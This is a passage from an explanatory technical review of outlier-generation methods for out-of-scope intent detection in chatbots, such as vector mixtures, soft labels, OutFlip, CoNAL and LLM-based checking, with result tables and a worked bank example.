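This point lies on the line between the two messages, a quarter of the way from PIN to fraud. No sentence corresponds to it, but the classifier can still train on it because its inputs are vectors. If "Please freeze my account" were at (2, 3), it would be 0.5 from the mixture and 2.2 from the PIN message, so the classifier would probably flag it. Values of θ near 0 or 1 give mixtures almost identical to a real message, and these are the hardest to separate from in-scope text.

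### How much the mixtures helped

Zhan and colleagues kept 25%, 50% or 75% of CLINC150's intents for training and removed the rest. They tested on messages with the kept intents, messages with the removed intents and CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests. The table gives F1 on unknown messages, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown messages that are flagged).

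| Outliers in training | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed sentences only | 36.9 | 28.8 | 48.3 |
| Mixtures only | 87.8 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| Both | 92.4 | 90.3 | 86.3 |
| Flagging every message | 88.9 | 75.4 | about 58 |

The last row follows from the make-up of the test set. With 25% of intents known, about 4,560 of the 5,700 test messages are novelties. A detector that flags everything therefore has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 88.9%, slightly better than the classifier trained on mixtures alone. That detector would be useless to a customer with a supported request. The 50% and 75% columns are better evidence for mixtures, which beat flagging everything there by about 10 and 22 points.

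Zhan and colleagues also trained a classifier without outliers. With 25% of intents known, its overall accuracy was 19.8%, against 88.4% for the classifier trained with both kinds of outlier. This comparison greatly overstates the gain, because the classifier without outliers had no extra class and no threshold, so it had to assign a known intent to every novel message. About 20% of the test messages had a known intent, so an accuracy of 19.8% means it classified nearly all of those correctly.

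A fairer comparison is with a detector that can reject messages without training on outliers. The best one in the paper combined an ordinary classifier with the local outlier factor, a method that flags points in sparse regions. Its F1 on unknown messages was 83.0% when 25% of intents were known, so training on outliers added about nine points. With 75% known, it added about three.

Even this gain depends on the dataset. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, list results for adaptive decision boundaries (ADB), a method that learns a boundary around each known intent and trains on no outliers. With 25% of intents known, the F1 scores on unknown messages were:

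| Dataset | ADB, no outliers | Mixtures and borrowed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Banking (77 intents of bank customers) | 84.6% | 80.1% |
| StackOverflow (20 programming topics) | 90.9% | 74.9% |

ADB also performed better on Banking and StackOverflow with 50% and 75% of intents known. Mixtures are a good replacement for borrowed sentences, but a well-drawn boundary with no outliers is also worth trying.

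#### Source and number of outliers

When training also included the mixtures, the source of the borrowed sentences made little difference. Zhan and colleagues replaced their half-million sentences with Banking messages or StackOverflow questions and tested on CLINC150 again. With 25% of intents known, accuracy was 88.4% with the original sentences, 89.4% with Banking and 88.4% with StackOverflow. The Banking result is surprising because CLINC150 also has banking intents, so some of those outliers may have resembled in-scope requests.

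Without mixtures, even a few dozen borrowed sentences improved detection, though much less than mixtures did. Adding more mixtures improved detection quickly at first and then slowly. On Banking with 75% of intents known, accuracy was similar over a wide range of mixture counts but dropped significantly at 5,000 per batch, compared with the usual 400.

Zhan and colleagues suspect that some of the 5,000 fell inside known intents. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that messages about transactions cluster around (3, 2). An equal mixture of the PIN and fraud messages also falls there, so the classifier would learn to reject messages in that area. Imbalance could also explain the drop. Besides the 5,000, those batches held 100 in-scope messages and 100 borrowed sentences, so about 98% of the examples belonged to the extra class. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

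### Soft labels for doubtful outliers

Lang and colleagues also found evidence that outliers can belong to known intents. When they plotted Zhan and colleagues' mixtures in two dimensions, some fell inside the clusters of known intents on all three datasets. This is only suggestive, because such plots distort distances. More convincingly, they generated outliers by replacing phrases in in-scope messages, asked crowd workers to label 1,000 of them, and found that up to 39% still had an in-scope intent. For example, "is it safe to travel to argentina" had become "is it safe to travel to Europe?", which is still a request for a travel alert.

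Their remedy, called ASoul, lets an outlier belong partly to a known intent. It replaces the label "100% extra class" with

soft label = α × original label + (1 − α) × weighted average of the labels of nearby examples.

The average covers both in-scope messages and outliers, and the closest examples get by far the most weight. Lang and colleagues set α to 0.11. Suppose a mixture lands at (3, 2), where transaction messages have 60% of the weight and outliers have 40%. Its soft label is then 0.89 × 0.6 = 0.53 for transactions and 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.4 = 0.47 for the extra class, so training no longer pushes the classifier to reject everything near that point.

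ASoul then refines the labels with two output layers that take the same BERT vectors as input. Each layer trains on labels in which the other layer's prediction has a 10% weight. The final detector also learns a boundary around each class, as ADB does, and rejects any message that falls outside all the boundaries.

Lang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on four kinds of outlier, with ADB boundaries in both cases. The table gives F1 on unknown messages with 25% of intents known, in percent:

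| Outliers | CLINC150, hard → soft | Banking, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | 93.3 → 95.4 | 84.9 → 91.5 |
| Replaced phrases | 93.4 → 94.0 | 87.1 → 89.8 |
| Borrowed sentences | 48.8 → 55.8 | 14.9 → 22.1 |
| Sentences from a trained generator | 24.3 → 27.5 | 9.0 → 13.8 |

Mixtures did slightly worse than replaced phrases with hard labels but better with soft labels, as one would expect if wrong labels had been hurting their results. But soft labels also helped borrowed sentences, which seldom overlap with a known intent. Lang and colleagues suggest that softer labels also keep the classifier from becoming overconfident.

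The benefit doesn't seem to come mainly from softening labels in general, though. When the researchers gave every known intent a small, equal share of each mixture's label, F1 on CLINC150 was 93.8%, much closer to the result for hard labels than to ASoul's 95.4%. Soft labels also helped less consistently when more intents were known. With 75% of intents known and outliers made by replacing phrases, soft labels lowered F1 from 72.0% to 69.0% on Banking and from 75.2% to 73.8% on StackOverflow.

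### What a mixture cannot represent

Better labels don't change where mixtures can lie. Each number in a mixture is between the corresponding numbers in its two messages. If the bank's known messages are at (0, 4), (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 0), all mixtures stay within the triangle with corners at (0, 4), (6, 0) and (0, 0), so none can have a first number above 6 or a second number above 4.

Now suppose that "How are my sports teams doing?" is at (9, 6). It is 6.66 away from the closest possible mixture and 6.71 away from the fraud message, so training on mixtures does almost nothing to make the classifier put the question in the extra class rather than in fraud.

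The limit holds in any number of dimensions. How far a mixture's vector extends in any fixed direction is θ times the value for one message plus (1 − θ) times the value for the other, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If a novelty extends further in some direction than every known message, no mixture can match it, however many the developer makes.

The classifier could still assign such a novelty to the extra class, but that depends on how it extrapolates. In 768 dimensions, even a new in-scope message usually lies slightly outside the region that the training messages span, so lying outside it doesn't make a message a novelty. In practice, the difficulty is with messages that lie far outside it.

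Borrowed sentences can supply examples there, which may be why adding them to the mixtures raised F1 from 87.8% to 92.4%. Zhan and colleagues didn't report results for near-scope and far novelties separately, so their experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

### Early ways of writing altered messages

Researchers have also generated outliers as text. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, a 2019 paper by Zheng, Chen and Huang, used an adversarially trained generator. One network turns a request into a numerical code, and another turns codes back into text. The generator learns to produce codes that a third network cannot distinguish from real ones, so the resulting text resembles real requests. Training also pushes the generator towards text whose intent a classifier cannot identify. The generated text included "Please obtain French" and "How can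 make my phone get".

Zheng, Chen and Huang tested these outliers on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's assistant, with 310 of its 1,310 intents held out as novelties. Training on the generated requests raised a classifier's AUROC from 72.7% to 73.8% on the held-out intents, and from 88.4% to 98.5% on a separate test of chitchat and nonsense. The outliers resembled in-scope requests, but they helped much more with messages far from the scope than with those near it. Replacing words at random in real requests, a much simpler method, achieved 73.2% and 96.3% on the two tests.

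They also had 20,000 unlabelled messages from user logs. Using these directly as outliers reduced AUROC on the held-out intents to 33.7%, well below chance, probably because many of the messages were in scope. Using them to help train the generator instead raised it to 75.9%. Unfiltered logs are therefore a risky source of outliers, even though they contain real novelties.

Lang and colleagues compared four sources of outliers with 25% of intents known. The same kind of generator did worst on CLINC150 and Banking, but it beat borrowed sentences on StackOverflow. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Zheng, Chen and Huang, who trained for low confidence, because Lang and colleagues used an extra class instead and also hid most of the intents.

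*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) makes outliers by changing in-scope messages one word at a time. It finds the word that contributes most to a message's predicted intent and replaces it with an unrelated word that should leave the classifier's loss low. It keeps the new message only if the classifier still predicts the original intent. The kept messages are ones the current classifier gets wrong, so the developer retrains on them and repeats the process, usually two or three times.

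When Choi and colleagues checked 200 outliers made from airline queries, 186 were correct. One error changed "fare" to "airplane" in a request for the cheapest round-trip fare. The new request belonged to another known intent, flight search, but the classifier still labelled it as a question about fares, so it passed the filter. Most of the other errors came from choosing the wrong word to replace.

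OutFlip's benefit was largest when few intents were known. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents, Choi and colleagues added its outliers to a detector that could already reject messages. Average F1 over all classes rose from 61.5% to 81.0% with 25% of intents known, and from 88.3% to 90.1% with 75% known. On a Korean dataset with 75% known, F1 fell from 90.6% to 85.7%. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to the Korean word vectors, which OutFlip needs to judge whether two words are related. The outliers also helped models that weren't used to make them. BERT improved greatly on SNIPS at all three settings when trained on outliers made with a much smaller network.

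### Mixtures with stronger encoders

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) still uses mixtures, but it mixes vectors from two language encoders instead of BERT. One is a general-purpose sentence encoder, and the other learned to represent the chatbot's kind of text by training on damaged, unlabelled messages. Both stay fixed while the classifier trains, so only about 1.6 million parameters need training. Each pass over the data adds 500 mixtures and 500 questions from SQuAD to the extra class. DROID also flags a message unless some known intent has a probability of at least 0.7.

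With 25% of intents known, DROID's F1 on unknown messages was 98.6% on CLINC150, 96.6% on Banking and 97.2% on StackOverflow, compared with the 90.3%, 82.7% and 52.2% the paper lists for Zhan and colleagues' method. Every mixture lies inside the convex hull of all the in-scope clusters together, meaning the smallest region without dents that encloses them, so DROID has the same geometric limit as the earlier method. Rashwan and colleagues describe mixtures as lying outside this hull, but this is often true only of the hulls of individual clusters.

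Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to all three test sets. For Banking, this raises the share of novelties from 75% to 82% and adds many messages that have nothing to do with banks, so DROID's 96.6% is not comparable with the 80.1% that Zhan and colleagues reported. Rashwan and colleagues also say they tuned the threshold only on in-scope messages, but their account of the experiments includes 221 borrowed sentences in the tuning data.

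Most of DROID's improvement probably comes from its encoders. On CLINC150 and Banking, F1 on unknown messages was already about 95% to 98% with few outliers and changed little as the number of outliers grew to 1,000 of each kind. Only StackOverflow clearly benefited from more outliers. The encoder made a larger difference on Banking. With 25% of intents known, replacing the adapted encoder with a generic one reduced F1 from 95.6% to 89.8% on unknown messages and from 90.8% to 65.6% on known intents.

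A good encoder may make outliers unnecessary. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use a small, unchanged encoder and train on no outliers. They split each intent's messages into two clusters, draw a boundary around each cluster and flag anything outside all the boundaries. On the same three datasets, their method beat all seven methods they compared it with, including ADB. They didn't compare it with DROID or with Zhan and colleagues' method, so it's unclear whether mixtures would improve this kind of detector.

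### Withholding the correct answer

A large language model can classify a message by choosing from a list of intents in its prompt. Removing a real message's correct intent from that list is a simpler way to make an outlier. For example, the right answer for "I need to change my PIN" becomes "out of scope" if the only options are "order checks", "routing number" and "spending history". The text is real and fluent, and the label is correct unless one of the remaining intents also fits.

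*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses such examples in a two-stage system. A small classifier handles the messages that resemble its training data. The others go to Llama 3.1-8B, a language model, along with descriptions of the three intents the classifier ranks as most likely. Llama picks one of the three or answers "out of scope".

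To train Llama for this, the researchers took five messages per intent and made two examples from each. One shows the classifier's three suggestions and has the correct intent as its answer. The other shows three randomly chosen wrong intents and has "out of scope" as its answer.

They tested the system on 6,492 real messages from a deployed assistant with 42 intents. When every message went to Llama, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. The share of flags that were correct hardly changed, going from 51.4% to 50.8%. In-scope accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.6%.

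On three public datasets, however, fine-tuning reduced in-scope accuracy:

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Curekart (fitness supplements) | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| SOFMattress (mattresses) | 80.6% | 74.3% |
| Powerplay11 (online games) | 59.9% | 54.7% |

Zaera and colleagues say that losses are more likely when the small classifier is poor, as it was on Powerplay11. This makes sense, because if the correct intent isn't among the classifier's three suggestions, a well-trained Llama will label an in-scope message out of scope. But accuracy fell slightly more on SOFMattress, so a poor classifier probably doesn't fully explain the losses.

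The training examples also differ from real use because their wrong intents are random, whereas the classifier suggests the intents that fit best. "Please freeze my account" would reach Llama with options such as "account blocked" and "report fraud", which are much harder to reject than "order checks". A developer could make harder examples by removing the correct intent and showing the classifier's next three suggestions.

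Developers use the same technique to teach language models when not to call a tool, such as a weather service or a calendar. *APIGen* (2024) describes 8,000 training examples made by removing either a tool needed for the answer or a detail the tool required. *Hammer* (2024) reports that training small models to choose the right tool made them worse at noticing when no tool fits. Its remedy was to add 7,500 examples that omit the correct tool and give an empty list as the answer.

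Newer evidence suggests that this lesson can be narrow. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) added tasks in which the needed tool was missing and the only correct answer was to decline. This didn't improve the model's ability to decline requests that matched none of the available functions on BFCL, a benchmark for tool use. On the benchmark's live prompts, that ability fell by 8.0 points.

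## How does a language model write examples that lie just outside the scope?

Mixing vectors and replacing words both start from messages the developer already has. A large language model can also supply intents the developer never collected, because its training text covers far more than one bank's messages. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) used a language model this way to train text classifiers. Their method, CoNAL, prompts a language model for the names of new classes and then for examples of each. CoNAL beat the earlier methods they compared it with, even though about half of the generated news stories they checked belonged to known classes.

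Xu and colleagues wanted outliers to be plausible, meaning that they look like the training data, and semantically novel, meaning that they belong to a new class. For the bank's chatbot, a Wikipedia sentence about glaciers is novel but doesn't look like a customer's message. "Pls change my PIN" is plausible but not novel, while "Please freeze my account" is both plausible and novel.

### From known labels to new messages

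CoNAL makes its outliers in four steps:

1. The developer gives a language model the known labels as the start of a list. For a news classifier, the instruction was "Generate a diverse list of news genres", and GPT-3 continued the list. A single continuation tended to stay within one narrow kind of label, so the researchers ran the prompt five times and pooled the results.
2. A program looks up the new labels in a large online thesaurus and drops synonyms of known ones. If "joy" is a known emotion, for example, "happiness" goes.
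3. The program picks one of the remaining labels at random and asks for an example of it. The prompt contains one labelled example from each known class, as a guide to style, and ends with the new label. GPT-J, a smaller open model, writes the text.
4. The program repeats the third step until it has enough outliers. Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 for each classifier.

They tested the method by holding out classes from existing datasets. If GPT-3 named the held-out class, they deleted that label, in case the model had seen the dataset in training. A developer would have no reason to delete such labels, since the aim is to guess real novelties. The method may therefore work somewhat better in use than in their tests.

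For the bank, the instruction could be "Generate a diverse list of requests that bank customers make", followed by the ten known intents. A model might continue with "freeze account", "direct deposit", "credit limit", "stolen card" and "settle a bill". "Settle a bill" means the same as the known intent "pay a bill", so it must be removed.

A thesaurus would probably miss a new intent that overlaps with a known one. In the CoNAL experiments, the synonym filter removed about a fifth of the new labels for emotions and for types of question, but only 2% for news genres and for relations such as "employee of". News genres can overlap without being synonyms. Most thesauruses have no entry for a phrase like "employee of", and intent names are usually phrases too. But a list of new intents is short enough for someone at the bank to read.

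The next prompt would show ten customer messages with their intents, including "I need to change my PIN", and end with "freeze account". The model could then copy the length and tone of real messages, and might write "Please freeze my account". But given the label "stolen card", it might write "Someone used my card yesterday", which belongs to the known intent "report fraud". Checking the labels doesn't prevent such errors.

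### How many outliers were really new

Xu and colleagues checked by hand the labels that remained after filtering. The table gives the percentage of each kind:

| Dataset | New class | Known class | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 81.7 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 83.9 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| TACRED (relations between two entities in a sentence) | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| TREC-10 (types of question) | 40.0 | 52.2 | 7.8 |

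Results on TREC-10 were poor because its classes are broad. The class "entity", for example, covers questions about almost any object or event, so a label that looks new often falls inside it. A chatbot with an intent called "account help" would have the same problem.

They then read 400 news stories generated for AGNews, 100 for each choice of held-out topic. Although 81.7% of the labels named a new class, only 41.3% of the stories came from one, and 50.5% were in scope. GPT-J often wrote a convincing news story about something other than the label. The label step still clearly helped, since only 26% of stories came from new classes when the prompt contained in-scope examples but no new label.

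In a run where science and technology was the held-out topic, one of the published examples is labeled "technology" and reports that Yahoo Japan plans to buy a majority stake in another company. A classifier that knows the topic "business" should accept that story, but CoNAL would use it as an outlier.

This contamination shows that fluent text from a language model can't be assumed to be novel. Lang and colleagues made outliers by replacing phrases, and up to 39% of those outliers were still in scope. That is less contamination than in the language model's text, but the two figures come from different datasets, so the comparison doesn't prove that phrase replacement is cleaner.

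### Why in-scope outliers damage a classifier

The uniform-output loss of outlier exposure works badly with these examples. On TREC-10, it reduced in-scope accuracy from 96.6% to 71.3% and AUROC for novelty detection from 76.6% to 74.2%.

Suppose one of the bank's outliers is "I'd like a new PIN". The ordinary classification loss trains the classifier to answer "change a PIN" to messages like this, while the outlier loss trains it to give all ten intents a probability of 0.1. If many correctly labelled PIN messages are nearby, the classifier should still rank the right intent first, but with less confidence. If there are few, the probabilities may be almost even, and a tiny difference can then put the wrong intent first.

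Xu and colleagues found that accuracy and AUROC on TREC-10 began to fall with more than 100 outliers. This was probably because many of the outliers were in scope and so had the wrong training target. TREC-10 had about 2,800 training questions and 100,000 outliers. If half of the outliers were in scope, as on AGNews, about 50,000 in-scope questions had the wrong target.

They ran two further experiments to test this explanation. In one, they used real held-out questions as outliers and mixed in some in-scope ones. With the uniform-output loss, accuracy fell as the in-scope share rose. In the other, they kept the 100,000 generated news stories but cut down the AGNews training set. With 30 training stories, the uniform-output loss lowered accuracy by up to 35 percentage points compared with plain training. With 300, the drop was still more than 25 points.

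A new chatbot is likely to be in this position. Five messages for each of ten intents is only 50 training messages, and a developer can generate thousands of outliers in an afternoon.

### The contrastive confidence loss

CoNAL's solution is a loss that doesn't require the classifier to be completely unsure about outliers. It only requires it to be less sure about them than about in-scope text:

loss = average over in-scope texts of [−log f_y(x)] + λ × average over pairs of [max(0, c(x′) − c(x))]

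The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, each pair consists of an in-scope text x and an outlier x′, and the confidence c is the largest probability the classifier gives to any known class. A pair adds to the loss only if the outlier has the higher confidence, and the amount added is the difference between the two confidences. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1 without tuning it. Each training step used 40 in-scope texts and 40 outliers, which make 1,600 pairs.

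The three-intent version of the bank's classifier gives the in-scope message "I need to change my PIN" a confidence of 0.94 and another in-scope message, "There's something odd about a payment", a confidence of, say, 0.55. The table compares three outliers, including the one that is really in scope. The last column gives the uniform-output loss minus 1.10, the lowest that loss can be with three intents.

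| Outlier | Confidence | Penalty against 0.94 | Penalty against 0.55 | Uniform-output loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please freeze my account | 0.86 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| How are my sports teams doing? | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| I'd like a new PIN | 0.90 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

The contrastive term averages 0.66/6, or 0.11, over the six pairs. It still treats "I'd like a new PIN" as an outlier, and training still lowers the classifier's confidence in it. But the penalty disappears once that confidence is no higher than the classifier's confidence in the odd payment. At 0.55, "change a PIN" is still easily the most likely intent, so the chatbot would give the right answer. The uniform-output loss keeps lowering the confidence until all three intents have a probability of 0.33.

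Training can also remove the penalty by making the classifier more confident about the odd payment. In each penalised pair, the term pushes the classifier's confidence in the outlier down and its confidence in the in-scope text up, equally hard. When the outlier is an ordinary in-scope message, both pushes act on the same kind of text, so they largely cancel over many pairs. They make the classifier's confidence in such messages more similar without lowering it for all of them.

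The penalty is also limited. With three intents, confidence is always between 0.33 and 1, so no pair can add more than 0.67. The uniform-output loss has no upper limit and is largest for the outliers the classifier is most confident about, which include many of the ones that are really in scope.

CoNAL's accuracy on TREC-10 was 96.4%, almost the same as with plain training, and on the other three datasets it was within 0.1 points of plain training. With very small AGNews training sets it lost some accuracy, but less than 10 points, and with 1,000 training stories it lost none. Lang and colleagues tackle the same problem with soft labels, which change an outlier's label instead of the loss function.

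### How well CoNAL detected new classes

Xu and colleagues trained BERT on 14 versions of the four datasets, each with one or more classes held out as novelties. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Outliers and loss | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain training | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| None, best earlier method (kFolden) | 84.7 | 72.5 | 85.3 | 53.1 | 73.9 |
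| Wikipedia text, contrastive | 81.0 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 45.2 | 73.7 |
| Generated without new labels, contrastive | 88.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 | 49.7 | 77.9 |
| Generated with new labels, uniform-output | 74.2 | 85.5 | 91.0 | 53.5 | 76.0 |
| **Generated with new labels, contrastive (CoNAL)** | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| Generated from the true label, contrastive | 92.0 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 51.2 | 80.6 |
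| Real held-out novelties, contrastive | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 | 88.0 |
| Real held-out novelties, uniform-output | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

kFolden trains several classifiers, each with one known class left out, and averages their probabilities. (The paper gives a mean of 74.1 for Wikipedia text, but its four figures average 73.7.)

CoNAL improved mean AUROC by 8.3 points over plain training and by 5.5 over kFolden. Most of the gain came from simply having plausible text to train on. Training on outliers generated without new labels already reached 77.9%, although only about a quarter of those checked on AGNews were from new classes. Generating new labels added another 1.5 points.

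The remaining weakness seems to lie mainly in GPT-J's examples rather than GPT-3's labels. When the researchers gave GPT-J the name of the held-out class, the mean rose only from 79.4% to 80.6%, so GPT-3's guesses at new classes were nearly as useful as the true label. When they used real texts from that class instead of GPT-J's examples, the mean rose to 88.0%. This agrees with the check on AGNews, where most of the labels were new but most of the stories weren't.

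For images, the names of outlier classes can be enough. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to name classes that look like the known ones, and an image that matches one of those names is more likely to count as novel. The method uses no outlier images and no training. On tests with novelties far from the known classes, it missed an average of 0.21% of novel images when set to accept 95% of known ones, compared with 2.68% for a similar method that used only the known names.

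The two rows with real novelties also show that the contrastive loss isn't better in general. With clean outliers, the uniform-output loss scored 96.7% and the contrastive loss 88.0%, and the uniform-output loss lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. The contrastive loss probably scores lower because it stops as soon as an outlier's confidence drops below that of the in-scope texts, which leaves only a small gap between them, while the uniform-output loss keeps separating them.

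Even with generated outliers, the uniform-output loss had a higher AUROC on AGNews than the contrastive loss (85.5% against 82.6%). When the researchers varied the size of the AGNews training set, the uniform-output loss overtook the contrastive loss at around 10,000 stories, though it still lost a little accuracy. Below 3,000 stories, it was worse than plain training. The right loss for a bank therefore depends on how many labelled messages the bank has and how carefully someone has checked the outliers.

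#### The failure on TACRED

Each example in TACRED is a sentence with two marked entities, such as a person and a company, and the classifier has to identify how they are related. Xu and colleagues trained on the six largest classes and held out the other 35. On this dataset, CoNAL judged 50.9% of pairs correctly, practically chance.

They suggest that the classifier relied on entity types. If a person and a company appeared together in only one known class, the classifier may have learned that such a pair always belongs to that class, and so confidently assigned a new relation between them to it. The bank's classifier might make a similar mistake if it learned that any message with the word "PIN" is a request to change one. A customer who asks whether a new card comes with a PIN would then get a confident wrong answer.

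Outliers for TACRED also had to contain exactly one marked subject and one marked object, and about 90% of GPT-J's attempts didn't. But bad outliers can't fully explain the weak result on TACRED, since even real ones raised AUROC only to 63.1% with the contrastive loss. With the uniform-output loss, real outliers raised it to 89.0%, so the new relations were detectable.

#### Size of the generator and number of outliers

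The example generator didn't have to be large. Xu and colleagues tried models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and training with outliers from any of them worked better than plain training. Larger models generally gave better results. The differences were small on Emotion, probably because a tweet about despair can contain the word "despair" or a similar word.

GPT-J could also replace GPT-3 in the label step. Its lists were shorter and messier, so the researchers ran the prompt 100 times instead of five and threw out any label that contained punctuation. Mean AUROC was 78.7% with GPT-J's labels and 79.4% with GPT-3's.

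The researchers used a measure that combines classification and detection to see how many outliers a classifier needs. The classifier answers the test examples in order of confidence, and the measure averages its accuracy as the share of answered examples grows. Any answer to a novelty counts as wrong. On this measure, 1,000 outliers were enough to improve on plain training on all four datasets, and most of the datasets needed far fewer. Generating 100,000 took several hours on one graphics processor, so for many developers 1,000 will be a sensible number to start with, and it is also few enough for a person to read.

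The gains are unlikely to come from language models copying test sets they had memorised. Xu and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-3's training data, so they counted how many short word sequences the generated outliers shared with the test examples. On AGNews, 1.3% of the seven-word sequences in the outliers also appeared in the test set, compared with 6.7% for real stories from the held-out topics. The outliers also overlapped less than real novelties did on the other three datasets.

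### Are outliers from newer models more often new?

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-J from 2021, and both are far weaker than today's models, so the 41% may not apply to current ones. Researchers still use the same basic method, but recent studies mostly report how well the finished detector works rather than how many of the outliers were really new.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs*, work with collections of scientific papers linked by citations. Their program uses a language model to invent papers on new topics and links each one to a few real papers. The prompt has four stages: identify the field that the known topics belong to, choose topics outside the known ones (some close to them and some further away), pick one that suits the linked papers, and write the text.

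Their loss is also a close relative of CoNAL's. It compares a real paper with a linked invented one, but uses energy instead of the largest probability and requires a gap γ between the two:

max(0, γ − (E(x′) − E(x)))

Here x is the real paper and x′ is the invented one, and novelties should have higher energy. A pair adds to the loss until the invented paper's energy exceeds the real paper's by at least γ. In CoNAL, a pair stops adding to the loss as soon as the two texts are in the right order.

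Ma and colleagues tried four generators. The table gives AUROC in percent on three collections, with whole topics held out as novelties:

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, no outliers | 82.0 | 71.5 | 60.5 |
| Best earlier method | 93.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Outliers from Llama 3 8B | 94.3 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Outliers from Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| Outliers from Gemma 2 9B | 93.4 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
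| Outliers from GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

All four beat the best earlier method, and they differed by about two points at most. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the generated text with random text from other datasets made detection worse, so plausible outliers helped here too. These results don't show how many of the invented papers were really on new topics, because a loss based on comparing pairs can work well despite contamination, as CoNAL's did.

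Other recent papers get the labels from different sources. *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model propose candidate labels and then generates outliers from them, but warns that this approach depends on how well the model knows the existing classes. That warning matters for a bank whose intents include the names of its own products, which the model may not know. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the developer already knows the names of the novel classes, as in CoNAL's test with the true label.

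#### Counts from related tasks

In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite requests to banking and other assistants so that the requests no longer expressed the original intent, as in "I don't want to order a pizza". Simply asking for a negation was unreliable. For example, GPT-4 turned "Are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" into "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on Delta", which is still the same question. So the researchers wrote the negated intents themselves, gave GPT-4 one of them with each request, and added six worked examples to the prompt.

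Human annotators then judged that nine of a sample of 59 rewritten requests, or 15%, still conveyed the original intent. That is much lower than CoNAL's 50.5%, but the task was easier. GPT-4 only had to avoid one known intent, using a negated intent that a person had written, whereas a new banking request has to fall outside all ten of the chatbot's intents.

Smaller models still sometimes write messages that don't fit the label they are given. In *How DDAIR you?*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write extra in-scope messages for one intent at a time. They used three encoders to represent each message as a vector, and called a message ambiguous if it was closer to the average example of another intent than to that of its own. Fewer than 20% of Mistral's messages were ambiguous on Banking and CLINC150, but on conversations with a hospital's reception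 robot, the figure was above 40% with two of the three encoders. The hospital dataset has only eight intents, and they are broad, much like the question types in TREC-10.

An encoder, rather than human judges, estimated these percentages, and the messages were meant to be in scope. But the same error spoiled many of CoNAL's outliers. In both cases, the model was given one label and wrote text that belonged to another. Castillo-López and colleagues reduced the error by sending each ambiguous message back for rewriting with the names of the intent they wanted and the one it resembled. The share of ambiguous messages fell with every round.

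Deleting the ambiguous messages was riskier than rewriting them. With two real examples per intent and one of the encoders, deletion raised a classifier's average F1 from 62.2% to 75.2% on the hospital data but lowered it from 56.6% to 49.6% on Banking. Rewriting the messages once gave 68.2% and 57.0%, respectively. On Banking, the encoder probably flagged some good examples that lay near another intent. A developer who deletes every outlier that resembles a known intent could likewise lose "Please freeze my account", the kind of example most useful for training the detector.

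#### Checking outliers near the boundary

Examples written by a stronger generator still need checking. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) use GPT-5-mini to write training data for classifiers that decide whether a text breaks a custom rule, such as a ban on revealing where employees are. Like novelty detection, this task needs examples on either side of a boundary. Their program first chooses the correct label, then prompts GPT-5-mini for a hard-to-classify text with that label.

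GPT-5-mini then checks each text in a debate. One copy of the model, the advocate, always defends the chosen label. Two other copies act as judges and can revise their verdicts over two rounds. The program keeps the text if both judges agree with the label, and otherwise sends it back with their objections for rewriting.

A classifier trained on the checked texts was right on 85% of human test data, compared with 58% when the texts were neither checked nor rewritten, and 53% when a single copy of the model criticised and revised its own text. Mazza and Levi think that a model on its own tends to confirm its first judgement.

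Mazza and Levi conclude that the unchecked texts contained many wrong labels. Their experiment doesn't measure how many, because the debate also improves texts by rewriting them. In one task, more than 30% of 1,350 debates did not reach immediate agreement on the chosen label, but some of those texts eventually passed. The share of wrong labels is probably higher here than among ordinary near-scope outliers, because Mazza and Levi asked for difficult cases.

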